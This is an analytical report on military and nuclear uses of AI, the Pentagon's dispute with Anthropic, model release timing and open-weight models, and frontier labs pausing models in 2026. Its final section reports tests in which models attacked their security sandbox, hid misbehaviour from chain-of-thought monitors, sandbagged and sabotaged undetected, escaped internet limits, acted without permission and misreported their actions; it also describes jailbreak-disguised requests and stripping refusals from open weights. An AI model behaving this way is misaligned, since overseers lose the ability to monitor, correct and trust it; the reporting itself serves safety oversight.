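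Section 1638 of the US defence act for the 2025 financial year also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. A law is harder to reverse than a policy review, because a new president can't drop it without Congress. But it leaves open the practical questions that Scharre and Depp raised about the policy, such as whether an officer may simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation or whether somebody must first examine the data and form a judgement.

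On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that is not legally binding, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

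The nuclear powers could cast these votes and still want humans to decide. France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their commitment to human control in their *Explanation of vote* (2025), but objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The Trump administration also opposes this kind of rule-making in general. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution about military AI, it promised to reject any UN effort to assert control over the technology. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India, which had abstained, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

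According to RSIS, Russia argued that it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Russia has joined neither the American, British and French commitment nor the American and Chinese one. Perimeter might satisfy a loosely worded promise of human control because, as outsiders describe it, an officer still carries out the launch. A useful promise would have to specify who decides, what that person can see, and how long they have to decide.

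At a U.N. conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, regular examination of whether a country's nuclear systems could allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of its weapons. A government can review its own systems without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take AI into account, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that older reviews could assume that equipment behaves as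 designed, that testing can prove it reliable and that people make the important judgements. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also wants attention to intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, because AI used there can influence a crisis without being part of the command system.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. A review could start by tracing a warning from the sensor to the president and listing every program that alters it. It could then feed false alarms into exercises and count how many the officers catch with and without AI. If they caught 95% without it and 40% with it, the government would know that keeping a human in the loop was a weak safeguard when officers used AI.

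The main weakness of these reviews is secrecy. A government can ignore its reviewers, and its rivals can't see whether it has fixed anything. But each state has a selfish reason to hold a review, since acting on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. Two rivals could also exchange their review methods without revealing the results.

Decisions about releasing AI models to the public have little effect on AI in nuclear warning and command, because states buy or build these systems themselves. Northrop Grumman's missile-tracking software, for example, is a specialised program that the public would never have used. A defence ministry can also order a private version of a general model, or copy an open-weight one onto an isolated network. Withholding a model from the public could slow outside hackers and forgers for a while, but it would not fix a badly designed warning system. A company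 that supplies a ministry has more influence through its contract, which can limit what the ministry may do with the model if the ministry agrees.

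## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected two limits in Anthropic's terms for military use, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept both limits, and the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly using software that included Anthropic's model Claude to help choose targets.

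### From satellite image to strike

That software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. A language model is only one part of it. The work runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply data.
2. Image-recognition programs, which are not language models, mark objects such as vehicles and missile launchers.
3. Maven combines the results into one picture of the battlefield.
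4. A language model can summarise the intelligence on a place, answer an analyst's questions and suggest which targets matter most.
5. Maven recommends a weapon for each target and drafts a plan for the strike.
6. Officers and lawyers review the target, and a commander approves or rejects it.

Officials have confirmed parts of this publicly. The Pentagon's chief AI officer described how Maven combines its data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command that fought the war, said AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools.

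Claude's part in step 4 is less certain. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) confirmed that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A Washington Post report, carried by The News International, said Claude was embedded in Maven during the Iran campaign, citing unnamed people familiar with the system. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is right, a tired reviewer would be given an argument for the strike before starting the review.

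American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That is one target every 86 seconds. If a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each, the work would take 500 hours, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, especially since it had listed many of the targets years earlier. But at the same error rate, a faster system makes more mistakes. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, so even 99.9% accuracy would have meant 13 wrong targets.

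Maven gave the United States more targets, but the speed of the strikes has not won the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

### The school in Minab

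On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports counted at least 168 dead, most of them children under 12, and a United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

Sources told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and unnamed sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. It argued that AI would probably have noticed the new wall or found the school online. That may overestimate the AI, since Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had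 recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because its records still listed the site as a military base, and a person could have approved it for the same reason. As with nuclear warnings, a human check helps only if the reviewer has a separate source of information.

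It may also be impossible to find out how often AI contributes to such errors. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes in an earlier campaign had relied on machine learning. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prevented the Minab strike, because neither covered targets that a person approves.

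### The ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes events that both sides largely accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

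In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

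Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He thought such weapons might eventually be necessary, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable.

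At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

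Anthropic stood to earn at most $200 million over two years from the agreement, but feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Over 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The Pentagon had much more leverage than Anthropic, even though it was relying on Anthropic's model in a war.

### What "lawful" would allow

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Putting both limits in the contract could still restrict the military, because the law and the Pentagon's own policy leave room for both uses. If buying data is legal, for example, a promise to obey the law does not stop the government from analysing that data with AI. Fortune (2026) also suggested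 that the two sides could be using different definitions of "surveillance" and "autonomous".

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

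The human judgment can come before the moment of attack. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles has used judgment by deciding when and where the gun may fire. The directive is also only a policy, and a defence secretary can change it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could therefore connect Claude to a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews. Maven is not such a weapon if, as Cooper said, a person decides on every strike.

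OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published applied the weapons limit only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software on the models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did.

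### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government initially claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but later backed away from that claim.

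The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result. In April it had declined to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. The law in this case also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that this did not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also concluded that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, caused the designation.

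The majority has a point about future versions of Claude, because Anthropic decides what each one is trained to refuse. But every AI supplier makes such decisions, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the majority's reasoning could apply much more widely. By the same logic, a transport company that refused to send its drivers into a war zone without protection might count as a supply chain risk.

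On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

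The rest of the government is buying more of Anthropic's AI. On 27 October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed on a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state, local and tribal governments. About 500 government organisations now use Claude, by Anthropic's count, and weekly use of its government version has grown eightfold since February, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The agreement does not cancel the Pentagon's designation, and a government can reasonably demand more from a supplier of military software than from a supplier of software for office work. But news outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Claude Mythos Preview, and that is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

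### Who should decide

The government holds that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 requiring the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. That would have been a poor arrangement, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

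Anthropic holds that a maker may refuse to supply its product for tasks it thinks the product can't do safely. For example, a helicopter maker that knows its rotors ice up in extreme cold can refuse to supply them for Arctic flights, and an army that flies them there anyway is taking a risk the maker understands better than the army does. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

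The two principles can usually coexist, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and Anthropic can decline to sell. They conflict if no other model is good enough, or if the government punishes a company for declining. Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because it knows more than the Pentagon about how its model fails but has no special expertise in how far a government should be able to watch its citizens. Congress could settle that question with a law that binds every supplier. Anthropic's refusal did not bind other suppliers, and the Pentagon found a replacement the same day.

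### What a developer still controls

In September 2026 Anthropic reported two attempts to use Claude for weapons without any government's approval. In one, somebody sought advice on targeting American naval forces. The other involved work that could have supported biological weapons. On its public service, Anthropic can sometimes block such requests automatically as they happen, and it can close the account. Its reports omit undetected attempts, so these two cases are weak evidence of how many there were.

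Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov. A monitoring program scores the risk of each request, but it can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic therefore can't see what an American officer asks about attacking an Iranian ship, though it may be able to stop a member of the public who asks for help attacking an American one.

| What the developer can do | Public version of Claude | Claude Gov | Open weights |
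|---|---|---|---|
| See users' requests | Yes | No | No |
| Make the model refuse | Yes, through training and filters | Only through training | Only through training, which users can undo |
| Cut off a user | Yes | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | No |
| Change the model | At any time | Only by supplying a new version, which the Pentagon tests first | No, because old copies remain |
| Enforce its terms | By closing accounts | Through the contract and the courts | Through the courts, if it can find the user |

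A state can be almost as hard to monitor as a person running an open-weight model on a private computer. But a state is a known customer that signs contracts and comes back for new versions, and its legislature can question it. In March, for example, more than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target.

A developer that sells to a state therefore has most of its control before it hands the model over, while it is training the model and negotiating the contract. It could propose that the armed forces use each new version first in exercises, then in planning, and only later in live operations. But the state would have to agree to every step, and the developer would learn from each one only what the state chose to share.

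## How long holding a model back helps: GPT-2 and open-weight models

Holding a model back gains time, but only until someone else releases an equally capable one. OpenAI ran into this limit in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs. In 2026 the limit comes mainly from open-weight models, most of them Chinese, which reach the level of the best closed models within months.

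### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

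Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reviewed those nine months for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI had given four research groups early access. One group, at Cornell University, had GPT-2 continue real New York Times articles, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real articles. Without this selection, the largest version did only slightly better than the second largest. So publishing the full model in November added little to what anyone could already download.

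OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, though on a website with few machine-written posts, most of the posts it flagged would be written by people.

OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but OpenAI found no sign that they had the skill to do it or had written any code for it. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Their evidence can't show whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary, since the forums would have been quiet in either case.

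Meanwhile, students copied the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his copy, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that the model could be copied. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought that the staged release wasn't "particularly useful in this case because the work is very easily replicable", but that it might set a precedent.

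The industry mostly chose instead to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a hosted service, which let it monitor how people used the model and cut off their access. It could not do this with GPT-2. A company can also charge for a hosted service, which probably made the choice easier.

A stage can also end before the developer wants it to. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

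### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI came to favour frequent releases in small steps, which it calls iterative deployment. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Tests before release can't cover everything that millions of people will try.
2. Schools, regulators and security staff seldom prepare for a system they have never seen.
3. If releases are frequent, each one is only slightly more capable than the last, so mistakes appear while they are still cheap to correct.
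4. A long delay lets ability build up in private and then reach the public all at once.

The release of GPT-2 partly supports this. Once versions were public, programmers used them to complete code and correct grammar, and outside researchers tested their detectors on them. Microsoft had already learned about misuse from its chatbot Tay, which users taught to post offensive tweets. Microsoft removed it, apologised and promised to think harder about misuse.

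Tay's harm was visible at once and easy to stop. Releasing a model to learn about its problems works much less well when the harm is hard to notice, like a slight political lean in an assistant, or impossible to reverse, like an epidemic. It also works better for hosted models than for open weights, which the developer can't correct after release.

Staged release can answer part of the argument if the early users are varied enough. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose those users, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing.

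### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Raschka (2026) did this for general ability on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

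Several organisations have made similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its measurements since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American government counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

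| Date | Who measured | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |
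| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. The real gap may be wider than most of these figures, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them.

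A model can also be close to the best in general ability and far behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

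That reassurance did not last long. On 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 browser flaws and that it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected others to need 6 to 12 months to build a comparable model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still placed GLM-5.3 further back, using an index that combines many tests. The index is a better guide to overall hacking ability, but an attacker who wants to break into a browser needs only the skill that the browser test measures.

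Z.ai reached this level without training a new model from scratch. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It had let the model practise finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group with enough money and computing power could have attempted similar post-training. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives others a starting point for more dangerous versions.

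### Copied abilities and removable safeguards

Some of the catching up may come from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs less than working out how to produce such answers independently. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

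The Decoder saw Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation against Moonshot. This makes some sense, because the public versions of closed models refuse or divert many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking. But the results are weak evidence, because they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

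The effect of a delay also depends on how much rivals rely on distillation. If they need to copy the model, they can't start until they have access to it, so holding it back for three months could hold them back for nearly three months as well. Rivals who can make the same progress independently keep working in the meantime, so the delay doesn't slow them down. GLM-5.3's training suggests that at least some hacking ability can be developed independently.

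With open weights, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users can train that away. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal performance. Some models refuse little to begin with. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

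### What a delay buys

For software flaws, the value of a delay depends on how fast people repair them. If the number of exposed systems halves every 60 days, the share still exposed after a delay of *t* days is:

0.5^(t ÷ 60)

After a 60-day hold, half of the systems are still exposed, and after a 180-day hold, one eighth are. The table compares this invented rate with a much slower one, where the number of exposed systems halves every 360 days.

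| Length of hold | Still exposed, halving every 60 days | Still exposed, halving every 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 85% | 97% |
| 60 days | 50% | 89% |
| 90 days | 35% | 84% |
| 180 days | 12.5% | 71% |

These figures hold only if no equally capable model is released first. If another company publishes one on day 90, attackers can use it while 35% of systems are still exposed, even if the original developer waits until day 180. The second 90 days of waiting then do little to stop attackers but still keep the model from defenders who lack access. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind in hacking, so a year's delay would probably be largely wasted.

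The table also shows that the speed of repair can matter more than the length of the delay. A 60-day hold at the fast repair rate protects more systems than a 180-day hold at the slow rate.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks is long enough to find some faults in the model, but at either rate in the table, most of the world's software would still be exposed.

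A published fix can even help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. The date that matters is therefore when users install a patch, which may be well after programmers write it.

Delay helps much less against persuasion, because people will probably be about as open to a persuasive argument six months later. OpenAI hoped in 2019 that the public would use the time to learn to distrust what it read, but participants in the 2026 debating experiments were still poor at spotting a chatbot's false claims. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot also doesn't need to wait for a rival to the withheld model, since British researchers made a small downloadable model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.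 A short delay is still useful if the developer uses it to measure and remove any political lean in the model.

Delaying a model's release helps less against biological weapons. Vaccines and checks on orders of synthetic DNA could reduce the danger, but they take years to develop or spread, so a few months would achieve little unless the developer used the time to build better safeguards.

### The case for open weights

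AISI lists privacy, the freedom to adapt a model and reliability among the benefits of open models. It counts reliability because a supplier can't alter or withdraw a copy that someone else runs. In June, an order from the American government took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Nobody could have taken an open model on a hospital's own servers offline that way. Linguists can also adapt an open model to languages with little written text.

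Open weights also help independent researchers. Some safety research requires the weights because it examines what happens inside the model, and AISI has a team that does this. Outsiders studying a closed model depend on the company's permission and can lose access.

Open models can also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping. The break-in involved OpenAI's models. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects. It argued that a world with open means of attack also needs "an open shield".

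A good open model also limits a supplier's leverage over its customers by giving them an alternative. The effect is visible in prices. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in the three years before Mozilla's July 2026 report. Mozilla attributes much of this fall to open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the price cuts that followed Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek in 2024 support its account.

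But open weights spread power less widely than the word "open" suggests. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download the model can't run it. Models that fit on a single chip are far weaker. Of the ten models that handled the most text on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, eight were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Open weights therefore reduce dependence on a few American companies partly by shifting it to a few Chinese ones, which people rely on for the next version.

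### What evidence would settle a release

In June 2026, the best open model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. It was therefore premature for Uren (2026) to argue that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was already too late to keep strong hacking models from attackers. But the argument raises the right issue, which is marginal risk, or how much harm a release adds to what is already possible.

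Open models should be compared with what attackers can actually use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to compare abilities, but most attackers face those safeguards. A somewhat weaker open model can therefore still add a lot of risk if it helps with requests that the closed models block. It adds much less if attackers can easily get round the closed models' safeguards.

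By this standard the last version of GPT-2 added little, since the version before it was already public and almost as good. Kimi K3 was a modest step beyond GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24% on the browser test. GLM-5.3 was a larger step. It scored 54% in Z.ai's own run of that test, and in another of Anthropic's tests it took full control of 4% of targets, while GLM-5.2 had taken full control of none. Attackers had no unrestricted model of equal strength, so there was a good case for holding GLM-5.3's weights back longer than two weeks.

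*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, and points to Kimi K3's failure to take control of any browser target. But that failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which does much better on the same test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that such open models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so his warning needs supporting evidence. Some began to appear that month, when researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

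A controlled trial would give better evidence than warnings or test scores. Researchers could ask novices and professional hackers to attack the same isolated practice network. Half of each group would use the new model, and the other half would use the best open model already available. If 30% of novices succeeded with the new model and 28% with the open one, the release would add little risk from novice attackers. If the figures were 30% and 5%, the case for waiting would be strong. A second trial could measure how much faster defenders find and repair flaws with the new model.

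As with persuasion, the trials should also include a fixed older model, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed. Z.ai had vetted security partners working with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and those partners could have run at least a small version of such a trial.

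## OpenAI and Anthropic hold models back in autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two leading AI companies slowed down because their safety work had not kept pace with their models. OpenAI delayed one model before releasing it, dropped the next and released the one after that. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, and postponed training its next model. The companies took several of these steps before they had a product to sell, because a model can do harm even when only its maker uses it.

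### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

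OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring programs now had to watch every such run and every test in which a strong model used tools. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, which could still give a fast agent up to an hour to do a lot.

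By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless judged the new safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

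Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised with known tricks, compared with 59% for Sol. But refusals alone wouldn't reliably stop a persistent attacker. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time.

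1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

OpenAI therefore also has to watch for repeated attempts, and it makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security system instead. Without safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

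But Astra was harder to monitor. To monitor a model, developers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI fairly points out that Astra was instructed to do this. Still, the monitoring result weakens the good results on behaviour, because a developer has less reason to trust those results if the model could hide misbehaviour.

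Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again after an agent got past its internet restrictions. On 28 September, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model also sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside services when this could be unsafe.

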